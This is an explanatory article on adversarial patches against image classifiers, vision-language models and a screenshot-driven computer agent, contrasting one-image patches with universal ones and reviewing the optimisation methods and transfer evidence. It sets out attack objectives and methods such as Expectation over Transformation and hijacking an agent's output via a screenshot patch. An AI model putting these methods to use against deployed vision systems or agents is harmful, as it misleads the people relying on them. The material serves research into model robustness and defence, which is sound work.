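# Why adversarial patches trained on one image fail on others

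## What an adversarial patch is and how it is trained

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image in which an optimised pattern replaces the original pixels and makes a vision model err. The pattern may stay digital, or someone may print it and stick it to a real object. The best-known example comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). The image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the same table and the banana still in plain view, VGG16 labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

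Nine years later, patches also defeat models other than classifiers. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, pasted one fixed patch over about 6.5% of the camera input of FastWAM, a robot-control model. FastWAM had succeeded in 97.65% of its trials on 40 simulated tasks, but with the patch in place it never succeeded. Some of that drop could come from hiding a corner of the picture, so careful experimenters also run a random-patch control, which uses an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. With the control, FastWAM still succeeded in 81.45% of trials. Covering the corner therefore accounts for about 16 points of the drop, and the optimised pattern accounts for the other 81.

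Every adversarial patch is made by optimisation, and the images used largely determine where it will work. A one-image patch, fitted to a single image at a single position, usually fails on another photograph or even when moved one pixel to the side. A universal patch, fitted to many images, also works on held-out images, which were not used to optimise it. The one-image patch has overfitted, meaning that it succeeds on its training images or positions and fails on new ones. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and their disagreement depends on details of what the optimiser computes.

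### Pixels, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes in a long list of numbers and gives out a shorter one. A colour picture 299 pixels wide and 299 high holds 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly rescales it to lie between 0 and 1 before the network receives it. The network passes these values through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that its training has fixed, and ends with one score per class. A network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes and so produces 1,000 scores. These scores are the logits. A last operation, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

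P(class c) = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

Three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead held the weights fixed and used backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, to find how a class score depends on each pixel. One backward pass gives a derivative for each of the image's 268,203 values, and together these derivatives are called the gradient. Raising a value slightly raises the score if its derivative is positive and lowers the score if its derivative is negative. The larger the derivative's magnitude, the more the score changes.

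Simonyan and colleagues approximated the score of a class near a given image I₀ as w · I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. The approximation gets worse farther from I₀, so an optimiser takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again. A different photograph has a different gradient, so a direction that helps on one may not help on the other. This method requires access to the network's weights. The American standards institute NIST (2025) calls attacks that assume full knowledge of the model "white-box".

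### Faint noise and patches

The adversarial changes that first drew wide attention were faint and covered the whole picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the network's training loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

With ε at 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image file on the scale that the network GoogLeNet uses, the change was invisible, but GoogLeNet's answer was wrong. They explained this with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size a, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by ε · a · n. The change per pixel is tiny, but n runs to hundreds of thousands, so the total shift can be large. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli,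 Fawzi and colleagues then found single faint patterns that change a network's answer on most photographs. Such a universal perturbation is related to the universal patch, but it changes every pixel and must keep each change small.

A patch obeys a different formula:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p holds the patch's pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The mask m is the same size as the image, with 1 wherever the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, so p replaces the original pixels under the patch and the rest of the image stays the same. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) built their patches this way in *LaVAN*, and Lu and colleagues use the same formula.

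Faint noise can change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas a patch can take any colour but only inside its mask. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic helps compare the two. In a linear model of a 299 × 299 image, where a is the average magnitude of the weights, noise of one 8-bit step (1/255) on all 268,203 values can shift the score by about 1,050a. A patch of 42 × 42 pixels, the size that Karmon and colleagues used, covers only 5,292 values, or about 2% of the image. On a mid-grey background, the patch can change each value by 0.5, which shifts the score by about 2,650a if the weights under it are of average size. The patch therefore shifts the score more than the noise does, but it is plainly visible.

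### Two objectives

An optimiser needs one number to push up. For a single image x and a fixed mask m, Karmon and colleagues chose a wrong class in advance, the target, and looked for the patch

p = argmax over p of [ S_target(x′) − S_source(x′) ]

in which x′ is the patched image and the source is the class that the network gives to the clean image. Only p varies. Brown and colleagues instead looked for

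p = argmax over p of the average, over x, l and t, of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

Here x ranges over a set of training images, l over positions in the image, and t over transformations such as rotation and scaling. A(p, x, l, t) is the image produced by transforming the patch by t and pasting it into x at l. This is the same as the mask formula, except that the mask's position now varies.

The formulas also differ in the quantity inside them, which is a difference of logits in one and a log-probability in the other. This matters less than the averaging, which separates a one-image patch from a universal one. Simonyan and colleagues had observed that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of its rivals fall. Karmon and colleagues wanted to control the target's score and its rivals' scores separately, so they push the target's logit up and the current winner's down.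 They report that working on logits speeds up the optimisation. For universal patches, they kept the logit difference and changed only the images and positions. Some attacks have no target class. In *PatchGuard* (2020), a paper about a defence, the test patches maximise the network's error on the true class, with a separate patch for each image and each of five random positions.

The two objectives would be almost the same for a linear network. Each pixel would contribute to the score independently, so the best patch at a given position would be the same for every image with the same source and target class. At that position, a patch trained on one image could fail on another only if the source class's lead over the target class was too large for the patch to overcome. Moving the patch could also make it fail, because each position has its own weights. Real networks are not linear over changes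 as large as a patch, so the background can affect which patch is best.

### One step of each

Karmon and colleagues put their patch near a corner, where it was least likely to hide the main object. At each step, the program pastes the current patch into the image, runs the network, and backpropagates the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit to the pixels. It then changes only the patch's pixels, moving each value slightly in the direction that favours the target. It repeats this until the network gives the target at least 90% probability or 10,000 steps have passed.

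If the patch must be a real image, each step ends by clipping its pixel values to the allowed range. For example, if an update raises a value from 0.98 to 1.03, the program resets it to 1, the brightest value a file can hold. A pixel at the lowest or highest allowed value is called saturated, and it stays there as long as the gradient would push it out of range, which is one reason patterns settle. Karmon and colleagues also ran their method without clipping, which they compared to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. On 100 held-out images, their universal patches made the target the top answer in 89% of attempts without clipping and 74.1% with it.

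Other groups use variations of this procedure. Lu and colleagues work on rescaled images, so they let pixels range from −1 to 1 and return any value outside that range to it after each of 500 updates. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) produce patches to train networks to withstand them. They use only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves by the same amount before it is forced back into range.

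A universal patch is trained by averaging over different images and random placements. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing models, was made using 20 images from 20 different classes. The program rotates the 50 × 50 patch by a random angle of up to 22.5 degrees, shifts it randomly by up to 68 pixels from the centre, pastes it onto an image, and computes the error on three networks. Rotating, shifting and pasting are all differentiable, so the gradient passes back through them to the patch. The program adds up the gradients from 20 × 3 = 60 such passes before changing the patch. Karmon and colleagues instead average over successive steps, each using one random image out of 100 and one random position, and stop after 30 successes in a row.

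Suppose the derivative for one patch pixel is +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 on four images. These sum to zero, so the pixel doesn't change, although the first image alone would have changed it a lot. A second pixel with a derivative of +0.1 on all four images does change. Averaging therefore discards changes that help on one image at the expense of others, and keeps changes that help on all of them.

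*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the averaging over transformations and named it Expectation over Transformation. Ordinary adversarial images often stopped working when photographed from another angle, so Athalye and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of the target class over random rotations, sizes, positions, lighting and noise, drawing new ones at each step. They tested the method on 1,000 images with 1,000 new transformations each, and the network predicted the target class 96.4% of the time on average. Their 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The method made subtle changes over an object's whole surface instead of using a patch. It averaged over views of one object, not over different scenes, and Brown and colleagues added the average over images.

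Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change the image more to work under a wider range of transformations. Brown and colleagues likewise needed much bigger patches than an attack on one image at one place requires. For contrast, they pointed to an experiment in which altering a single pixel of a 32 × 32 picture was enough to fool a network on most images.

### Transfer across what?

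An adversarial patch transfers if it still works after something changes, so "transfer" is vague unless the change is specified. Four kinds of change matter for patches.

A pattern can transfer much better across images than across models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet from 10,000 images. It changed GoogLeNet's answer on 80.8% of those images and on 78.9% of 50,000 held-out images, so transfer across images was nearly complete. On five other networks, the same pattern changed between 39% and 46% of answers. NIST and much of the security literature use "transferability" only for transfer across models. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of aerial imagery, compares each network's results with its own size-matched control, so that a network that any object of that size would disturb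 does not count as evidence of transfer.

Transfer across positions is about whether a patch still works when it is moved elsewhere in the frame. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tests this by pasting the ten patches of Pintor and colleagues at every second pixel, in three sizes, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Those patches were optimised with random shifts, so the test measures how evenly a universal patch works across positions. A one-image patch is trained without these shifts.

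Viewing conditions change when a camera moves around a patch fixed to an object. The patch covers fewer pixels from farther away and looks skewed from the side. *AdvScene* (2026) describes tests in which a fixed patch sits in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene while viewpoint and distance vary. Expectation over Transformation prepares a patch for such changes only within the range its maker chose. *Vision Transformers* (2025) uses rotations of up to 20 degrees, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, and modest changes in brightness and contrast.

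Evidence that a patch transfers in one way is not evidence that it transfers in another. Lu and colleagues optimised their patch on six frames from one robot task, and it also worked on the other tasks and on other models. In their simulated tests the patch was always at the same place in the image, so we can't tell from those results whether it would work at other positions.

### Stable and recurring patterns

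"Convergence" can mean two different things for a patch. A stable pattern is one whose pixels have stopped changing as optimisation continues, and a recurring pattern is one that optimisation reaches again from different starting pixels. These are working definitions, not established terms. Stability can be checked by continuing a single run and measuring how much the pixels still change, while recurrence requires several runs and a measure of similarity between their results.

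Two runs may each settle on a stable pattern, but not the same one. Runs may also keep producing the same broad shapes while individual pixels keep changing, which can easily happen when every step draws a new image. A finished patch isn't necessarily stable either. Karmon and colleagues' program stops once the target reaches 90% probability, and Lu and colleagues' stops after 500 updates, whether or not the pixels have stopped changing.

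Recurrence is the harder of the two to judge, because the answer depends on how similarity is measured. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their method five times on the same images in different orders, starting from a blank perturbation each time. The five perturbations look alike in texture, but they differ pixel by pixel. Their normalised inner product, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1 for any pair. Patches can also be similar in effect. Metzen and colleagues gave each of their patches a randomly chosen target class, to keep many of them from converging on similar patterns that all produce the same wrong answer.

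## What happens when a patch trained on one image is moved

The clearest evidence dates from 2018, when Karmon and colleagues made one-image and universal patches for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that was close to the best available at the time, and then tried to move them. All the patches were 42 × 42 pixels, covering about 2% of the network's 299 × 299 input.

### One image, one corner

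Each one-image trial optimised a patch for one random photograph, one random target class and one random spot near a corner, without clipping the patch's pixels to the valid range. Karmon and colleagues counted a trial as a success if Inception v3 gave the target class a probability of at least 90%, and 79% of the trials succeeded. The target class ranked first in 91% of the trials, and the network no longer predicted the original class in 98%.

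The number of trials is less clear. Karmon and colleagues describe 100 random combinations, then give the 79% as a share of 110, which would be about 87 successes, and shortly afterwards report 75 successes out of 100. The discrepancy matters little here, because the method worked for about three quarters of the combinations or more on any of these figures, and this section is about what happened to the successful patches afterwards.

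When Karmon and colleagues took a patch trained on one image and shifted it by a single pixel, Inception v3 went back to predicting the original class with high confidence. Pasting a patch onto a different photograph also failed, unless they included some of the source image around it.

It is unclear how much of the source image had to be moved with the patch. The paper describes "a border of about 25% pixels to each side", which could mean a quarter of the patch's width or a quarter of the image's. A quarter of the patch's width is about 10 pixels, so the moved block would be roughly 63 × 63 and fill 4.4% of the new picture. A quarter of the image's width is 75 pixels, so even a patch in the very corner would need a block of 117 × 117, or 15% of the picture. The narrow border would mean that the patch depends on the pixels immediately around it. The wide one would carry a fair part of the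 old photograph into the new one, making it less surprising that the model still gave the wrong answer.

The shifted patch is also a control, and in one respect a better one than a random patch, because it has the same pixels in the same arrangement and covers 41 of the 42 rows or columns it covered before. If the patch had originally worked by hiding a corner of the image, or because its pixels were brighter than the legal range allows, a shift of one pixel would have changed very little. Instead the original class came back, so the success must have depended on the exact alignment of pattern and image.

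Karmon and colleagues give no success rate for the moved patches and don't say how many they moved. They moved only patches with unrestricted pixels, so it is unclear whether a one-image patch in printable colours is equally fragile. Stopping optimisation at 90% may also have made the patches more fragile than necessary, because nothing pushed them to build up a margin. They did not check whether a patch optimised well past that point would survive a small shift.

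### The same size, trained on many images

Karmon and colleagues used the same network and patch size to make universal patches for 14 target classes, including baseball, jaguar, tree frog and volcano. They made one version of each patch with unrestricted pixel values and another with valid ones. They then pasted each patch into the bottom right corner of 100 held-out images, for 1,400 attempts per version.

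| Outcome | One-image patch on its own image, unrestricted pixels | Universal patch on held-out images, unrestricted pixels | Universal patch on held-out images, valid pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class at 90% probability or more | 79% | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class ranked first | 91% | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original class no longer ranked first | 98% | 100% | 78.9% |

The two columns with unrestricted pixels give the fair comparison. A universal patch on unfamiliar photographs came within two points of a patch made for the photograph under test at ranking the target first, but did much worse at the 90% threshold. Training on many images therefore only slightly reduced these patches' ability to change the answer, but made the network much less certain of the wrong answer. The test itself accounts for part of that drop in certainty, because Karmon and colleagues trained each one-image patch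 until it reached 90% on the same image and position they then scored.

Keeping the pixels within the valid range lowered the first-rank success rate by another 15 points. These patches tended to work completely or not at all. The network stopped predicting the original class in 78.9% of attempts and predicted the target in 74.1%, so it predicted some third class in only about one attempt in twenty.

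Karmon and colleagues slid the unrestricted patches across each held-out image, stopping at every second pixel, for about 16,600 positions per image. On average, the target reached 90% probability at 83% of the positions, and the network no longer gave the original class at 97% of them. A patch trained on one image worked at only one position and failed when moved one step sideways.

The 83% is much higher than the 43% in the table, even though the table uses the same threshold and, as far as one can tell, the same images and patches. The bottom right corner must therefore be a much harder position than the average one. A likely reason is that many positions in the sweep lie on top of the main object, where the patch hides the evidence it has to outweigh. If so, the rates of 89% and 74.1% understate how often these patches succeed elsewhere in the frame. The sweep did not include the valid-pixel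 patches, so the study doesn't show how success varies with position for patches that someone could print.

The averages also combine very different results for different classes. For the valid-pixel patches, Karmon and colleagues tabulated the mean probability of each target class on each class of test photograph. The baseball patch raised its target's mean probability above 0.9 on most classes of photograph, while the volcano patch never raised its target's above 0.49 on any. On photographs of academic gowns, the baseball patch reached only 0.18 and the other 13 patches stayed at 0.02 or below. With 100 photographs spread over some 40 classes, each figure rests on only two or three pictures. Even so, universal patches evidently work only on average, not on every photograph. Karmon and colleagues guess that a class with a large overall shape, such as a volcano, is harder to evoke in a small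 square than one with a distinctive local texture, such as a baseball.

### What generality costs

Brown and colleagues got their patches to work across images by making them larger. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random places on 400 random ImageNet images. They trained some patches against one network, some against five networks together, and others against four networks, testing these last on a fifth network not used in training. As a control they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did poorly by comparison, so size alone does not explain the effect.

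Karmon and colleagues read the success-rate curves published by Brown and colleagues as showing that, against a known network, a patch has to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of cases. By their reading, a disguised patch, which Brown and colleagues made look like a tie-dye peace sign, has to cover about 35% to work as often. On a 299 × 299 image, those shares correspond to squares about 95 and 177 pixels wide, while Karmon and colleagues used patches 42 pixels wide.

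Brown and colleagues did not measure attacks on one image themselves. They cited the one-pixel experiment, in which the altered pixel makes up 0.1% of the picture. Their own patch had to cover a hundred times as much of the picture, but the need to work on many images explains only part of that gap, because the two experiments differ in much more than the number of images. The one-pixel experiment used tiny pictures and counted any wrong answer as a success. According to Karmon and colleagues, a suitable pixel existed in about 70% of pictures under that rule, but in only 20% to 30% when the attacker had to produce a chosen class. The pixel also usually lay at the centre of the image, whereas Brown and colleagues placed their patches at random and required a chosen class every time.

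Karmon and colleagues kept their patches the same size, so their results give a better idea of how much area a patch needs to work across images and positions alone. At 2% of the image, a universal patch with valid pixels still ranked its target first in 74.1% of attempts. Brown and colleagues' patches needed five times that area, and much of the difference was probably needed for rotation, scaling and the higher success rate. Neither study varied these demands one at a time, so their results don't show how much area each one requires.

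### Newer models

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a developer post from January 2026, gives some reason to doubt that the one-pixel failure was a quirk of the design of Inception v3, which is about a decade old. The post concerns PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about pictures in words. Its image encoder cuts the picture into tiles and computes how they relate to one another, whereas Inception v3 slides small filters across the image.

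NVIDIA's example was a photograph of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?" Faint changes to the whole picture turned the answer from "stop" to "go" within 20 steps of optimisation. The engineers then confined the optimisation to a white square, to imitate a sticker. They write that the resulting patches were so brittle that the placement "must be pixel-perfect", and that such stickers would be unlikely to work in the physical world. They recommend Expectation over Transformation to address this. The post gives no success rates and does not test how far a patch can move, so this is only an engineer's observation, but it agrees with what Karmon and colleagues saw on a very different network.

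In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) trained the same attack on one image and on many, then tested both versions on new images. Their target was a software agent that operates a computer by taking screenshots and passing them to a vision-language model, in this case the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They altered one region covering about a seventh of the screenshot, and only faintly, so that it would look harmless to a person. Strictly speaking, this was not an adversarial patch, which can take any colour. An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced a fixed text of 33 or 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly.

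When Aichberger and colleagues trained a patch on one screenshot and one user request, the attack succeeded every time on that pair. It never succeeded on new screenshots, whether the patch was in a desktop background or a social media post, and whichever of the two target texts was used. The desktop attack failed even though the new screenshots differed mainly in the positions of the icons and the patch stayed in the same place. Changing the request reduced success less than changing the screenshot. With the original screenshot and new requests, between 57% and 100% of attempts still succeeded when the model always chose its most likely next token.

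A patch trained on 12 screenshots and 12 requests together also worked when both the screenshot and the request were new. Every attempt succeeded when the model chose the most likely token, and 75% to 90% did when it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. A patch for one desktop screenshot took up to 600 optimisation steps to train, and the universal version took about 20,000. For the social media post, the figures were 3,000 and 28,000. A version that worked on three related models at once took about 74,000 steps and still failed on a fourth.

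The fall from 100% to zero may look more abrupt than it was, because an attempt with a single wrong token counted as a failure. A new screenshot also changes part of the model's text input, because a separate program lists the buttons and text on the screen and gives that list to the model. Even so, the contrast between training on one screenshot and training on 12 is as sharp as the one in 2018, and here Aichberger and colleagues measured both cases.

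Varying the view of a single image is no substitute for adding images. *AdvScene* trained each patch on one view of one object, by default varying that view with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 12 pixels and changes of size. This helped a great deal within the original scene, where patches trained without any variation had almost no success away from their training view. But when a patch made for a book in one scene was placed on books in other scenes, its success rate fell close to the rate at which the classifier named the target class with no patch present.

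*AdvScene* compares one scene with others, and Aichberger and colleagues compare one screenshot with 12. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) also tests an intermediate case, in which the attack is trained on a single class of images. It adds faint noise to a whole tile of a tissue image, so it is only a parallel to the patch case. Noise fitted to one tile could badly mislead a model on that tile but carried over poorly to others. Noise fitted to one class of tissue cut the accuracy on that class from 97.37% to 1.42% on the training tiles, and to 29.80% on new ones. Noise fitted to tiles of every class left the accuracy at 14.10% on training tiles and 12.27% on new ones. The two pairs of figures are not strictly comparable, since one covers a single class and the other covers all of them, but the attack became weaker on its own training tiles as the training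 set grew broader, and the gap between training and new tiles closed.

A comparison from late 2026 in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same loss of strength. The attack, tested on four vision-language models, uses only the models' written answers, without access to gradients. It divides the picture into 49 tiles and alters at most four, in most experiments by no more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps, so it too falls between a patch and faint noise. In the single-image setting, the program chooses the most sensitive tiles of each picture separately. In the universal setting, the same alteration has to work on every picture and every question.

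The universal version needed more queries to the models and had weaker results in targeted attacks on all three image collections. Ai and colleagues attribute this to sensitive regions being in different places in different images, so that no fixed choice of tiles works for all of them. But they fitted the universal version to the entire test set, so their comparison measures how much harder it is to fit many images at once, and does not test either version on held-out images.

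## First explanation: the patch works only together with its training image

When a program optimises a patch on one photograph, everything outside the mask stays the same. The patch only has to produce a high target score in that one picture, so it need not contain a pattern that would raise the score by itself. Its colours may work only because of the pixels next to them. A feature is any pattern in the input that affects a network's scores, whether or not a person would recognise it. According to the first explanation, a one-image patch holds only part of a feature of its target class, and the training photograph supplies the rest. That other part is missing when the patch is pasted elsewhere. This would also explain why Karmon and colleagues could move their patches to a new photograph only with a border of the old one attached.

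Image networks mix a patch with its surroundings early on. A filter in the first layers covers only a few pixels, but at the patch's edge some of those pixels belong to the patch and some to the photograph. Each later layer combines neighbouring filter outputs, so deeper in the network nearly every value that depends on the patch also depends on the background. Training on one image can therefore produce a patch that works only with that image's background, while training a universal patch prevents this by repeatedly changing the background.

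### Separating the image from the perturbation

The main evidence comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They studied whether the image or the perturbation contributes more to the network's output, using faint perturbations over the whole image rather than patches.

Their method works for any two inputs a and b whose sum is c. The network, VGG19, gives 1,000 logits for each of the three. Most earlier work looked only at the highest logit, but Zhang and colleagues kept all 1,000 and treated them as one vector. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of a and those of c, and between the logits of b and those of c:

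r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y)

Here cov is the covariance of the two lists of logits and σ is the standard deviation of each. The correlation is 1 when one list is an exact increasing linear function of the other, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one is an exact decreasing linear function of the other. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 have a correlation of 1 with logits of 9, 7 and 5, because the differences between classes are the same. Zhang and colleagues treated the input with the higher correlation as contributing more to the answer.

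The first test used the sum of two ordinary photographs. In one example, the logits of the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the first photograph and 0.19 with those of the second. VGG19 classified both the sum and the first photograph as "wood rabbit".

To check that this was no accident, they repeated the test on 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. In 445 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 in these pairs and the lower one 0.27, and in 96% of them the sum took the class of the photograph with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the sum got a class that belonged to neither photograph. The two correlations were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33, as one would expect if neither photograph dominated. The high correlations also show that the logits below the top few are not random, since random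 values would not correlate so strongly across 1,000 classes.

For comparison, when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the photograph (pixels range from 0 to 1), the noisy photograph's logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with the clean photograph's. The logits of the noise alone had little correlation with the noisy photograph's at any noise strength.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the noise with a universal perturbation whose target class was "sea lion". This time the perturbation's logits had the higher correlation with the combined logits, and the photograph's correlation fell close to zero, about where the noise's had been. A person still sees mainly the photograph, but the perturbation dominates VGG19's scores. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the photograph acts like noise added to them.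 A universal perturbation without a target class gave a similar but weaker result.

By contrast, the logits of perturbations made for one photograph, with or without a target class, correlated only weakly with the logits of the photograph and perturbation combined, much as random noise had. The photograph's own logits correlated more strongly with the combined logits, yet VGG19 still gave the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that such perturbations "form concrete features only in combination with the image".

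Two things weaken this last result. Correlation fairly measures each input's contribution only if the inputs are independent, and a perturbation fitted to a photograph isn't independent of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the result as additional insight. Their main analysis also uses one randomly chosen photograph and one target class, with other examples in a supplement, so it illustrates the difference but is weaker evidence of how large the difference is.

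### Universal perturbations from unrelated photographs

If photographs are only noise to a universal perturbation, it should hardly matter which photographs are used to make it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making perturbations from four collections: ImageNet (which the networks were trained on), two object-detection collections, and one of scenes. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. Averaged over eight target classes, the perturbations from each collection made GoogLeNet assign between 58.9% and 60.0% of ImageNet test images to the target class. The differences between collections were also mostly small on four other networks.

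Plain white images and pure Gaussian noise worked less well than photographs as training backgrounds. Photographs seem to help because they are examples of the kind of background the pattern must overcome, even though their subjects don't matter.

A feature that is complete for one network may have little or no effect on another. With the sea-lion perturbation made for VGG19, that network classified 75.6% of test images as "sea lion". The rate was 44.5% on the closely related VGG16 and 0.02% or less on ResNet152, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

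### Do one-image perturbations contain any feature at all?

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found a matching difference for faint perturbations in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They made a separate perturbation for each of 256 images, using a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes such as bird, truck and fungus, and then shifted each perturbation across its own image. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the network gave the target class only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Universal perturbations of the same strength still had some success after shifts of various sizes.

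The same study contains evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a one-image perturbation has no features of the target class. Park and colleagues used a test that other researchers had devised. They chose a random target class for each training image, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and relabelled the image as that class. For example, a picture of a dog with a perturbation aimed at "boat" was labelled a boat. The perturbation was the only link between each image and its new label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

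The fresh network got 74.5% of the ordinary photographs right when trained with a separate perturbation for each image, and 23.2% when trained with universal perturbations. One-image perturbations must therefore carry a good deal of information about their target classes, and more than universal ones do.

Park and colleagues also varied the number of images behind each perturbation:

| Images behind each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
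|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network's accuracy on ordinary photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result because they fed the network a perturbation by itself, whereas the fresh network learned from thousands of perturbations, each still attached to its own image. Every one-image perturbation can contain traces of the target class that are too weak to outweigh a new photograph but add up over thousands of examples. The explanation's remaining claim is that a one-image pattern has no complete feature, meaning one that works without its image.

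### From faint noise to patches

All of this evidence concerns faint noise over whole images, so applying it to patches is an inference. There is some reason to think it holds, because a patched image is also the sum of two inputs, (1 − m) ⊙ x, the photograph with a black square cut out of it, and m ⊙ p, the patch on a black background. One could therefore compute Zhang and colleagues' correlations for patches, although they did not. If the explanation is right, the logits of a one-image patch on black should correlate weakly with those of the patched photograph, and the logits of a universal patch should correlate strongly.

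But patches and faint noise affect a network differently. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) trained a universal patch and a universal noise pattern to change the features in a late layer of ResNet50 as much as possible. On 10,000 held-out ImageNet images, the noise cut ResNet50's accuracy from 76.06% to 16.13%, and the patch cut it to 0.69%. On ResNet18, a smaller network not used in training, the noise cut accuracy from 70.14% to 33.19%, but the patch cut it only to 62.99%.

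The 50 features that the patch changed most in each image were often the same from one image to the next. Across 1,000 images, they included only about 13% of the layer's features. The noise spread its effect over many more features, and the ones it changed most were different from the patch's. The patch's effect was also strongest close to the patch, while the noise had an effect across the whole picture.

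We would expect that concentration near the patch if patches combine mainly with their immediate surroundings. However, Labarbarie and colleagues tested only universal patterns, so their results don't show whether a one-image patch depends on its background more or less than one-image noise does. The results do give reason to be cautious about applying any finding about noise to patches.

### Why the pixels settle

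The explanation also has to account for why a one-image patch reaches a definite pattern. With one photograph and one position, the gradient depends only on the patch's current pixels. In training a universal patch, each new photograph gives a different gradient even if the patch hasn't changed, and this sampling noise keeps pushing pixels back and forth.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied how faint perturbations on single images behave when they are optimised without sampling noise. Like Metzen and colleagues, they used sign-based steps of a fixed size and clipped the result. Fixed steps allow only a limited set of patterns. If the optimiser returns to an earlier pattern, it gets the same gradient and takes the same step as before, so it repeats the same sequence for ever.

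Doldo and colleagues found that attacks often fall into such cycles, and they used this to stop hopeless attacks early. Many of the cycles had only two patterns, and all the cycles they found lay at the edge of the allowed range. In one example, on a network for small CIFAR-10 images, the signs of successive gradients settled at a cosine similarity of about 0.7. For lists of +1s and −1s, cosine similarity is the share of entries that match minus the share that differ, so about 85% of the signs stayed the same from step to step and 15% flipped. If a value's gradient has the same sign at both steps of a two-step cycle, the value must already be at its limit, because otherwise it would keep moving and the pattern wouldn't repeat. Roughly 85% of the values in this example were therefore at their limits, and the rest jumped between two nearby levels.

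These cycles occurred on images where the attack had failed, because the program stopped as soon as an attack succeeded. Optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of their earlier steps, can avoid such cycles. Lu and colleagues used Adam, which has momentum, so their patch may not have cycled. Doldo and colleagues showed why a noise-free optimisation tends to settle, but they didn't measure patches.

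Saturation has a geometric explanation. If the score is roughly linear in the pixels, it is highest when each pixel value is at the top of its range where the derivative is positive and at the bottom where it is negative. The best pattern is then a corner of the box of allowed patterns. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) points out that the one-step sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues solves exactly this linear problem. It also reports that perturbations for CIFAR-10 images, optimised to convergence over many steps, ended up mostly at corners. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) compared attacks that don't use gradients and found that those searching only the corners generally worked better. A patch can change each pixel much more than faint noise can, so the linear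 approximation is worse for patches, and more of their pixels may end up at intermediate values.

Whether a pixel gets stuck at its limit depends on how the program enforces that limit. If the program clips the pixel after each step, the gradient remains available, and the pixel leaves the limit once its derivative changes sign. If the clipping is part of the function that the program optimises, the derivative beyond the limit is zero, and the pixel can get stuck there. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as a flat spot and avoids it by computing each pixel from the tanh of an unrestricted number, which always lies between −1 and 1. The pixel can then approach its limit but not pass it, though it moves more slowly as it gets closer. *TACO* (2024), which optimises camouflage textures for trucks, warns that clipping after each step can also lose useful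 gradient information when many pixels go out of range.

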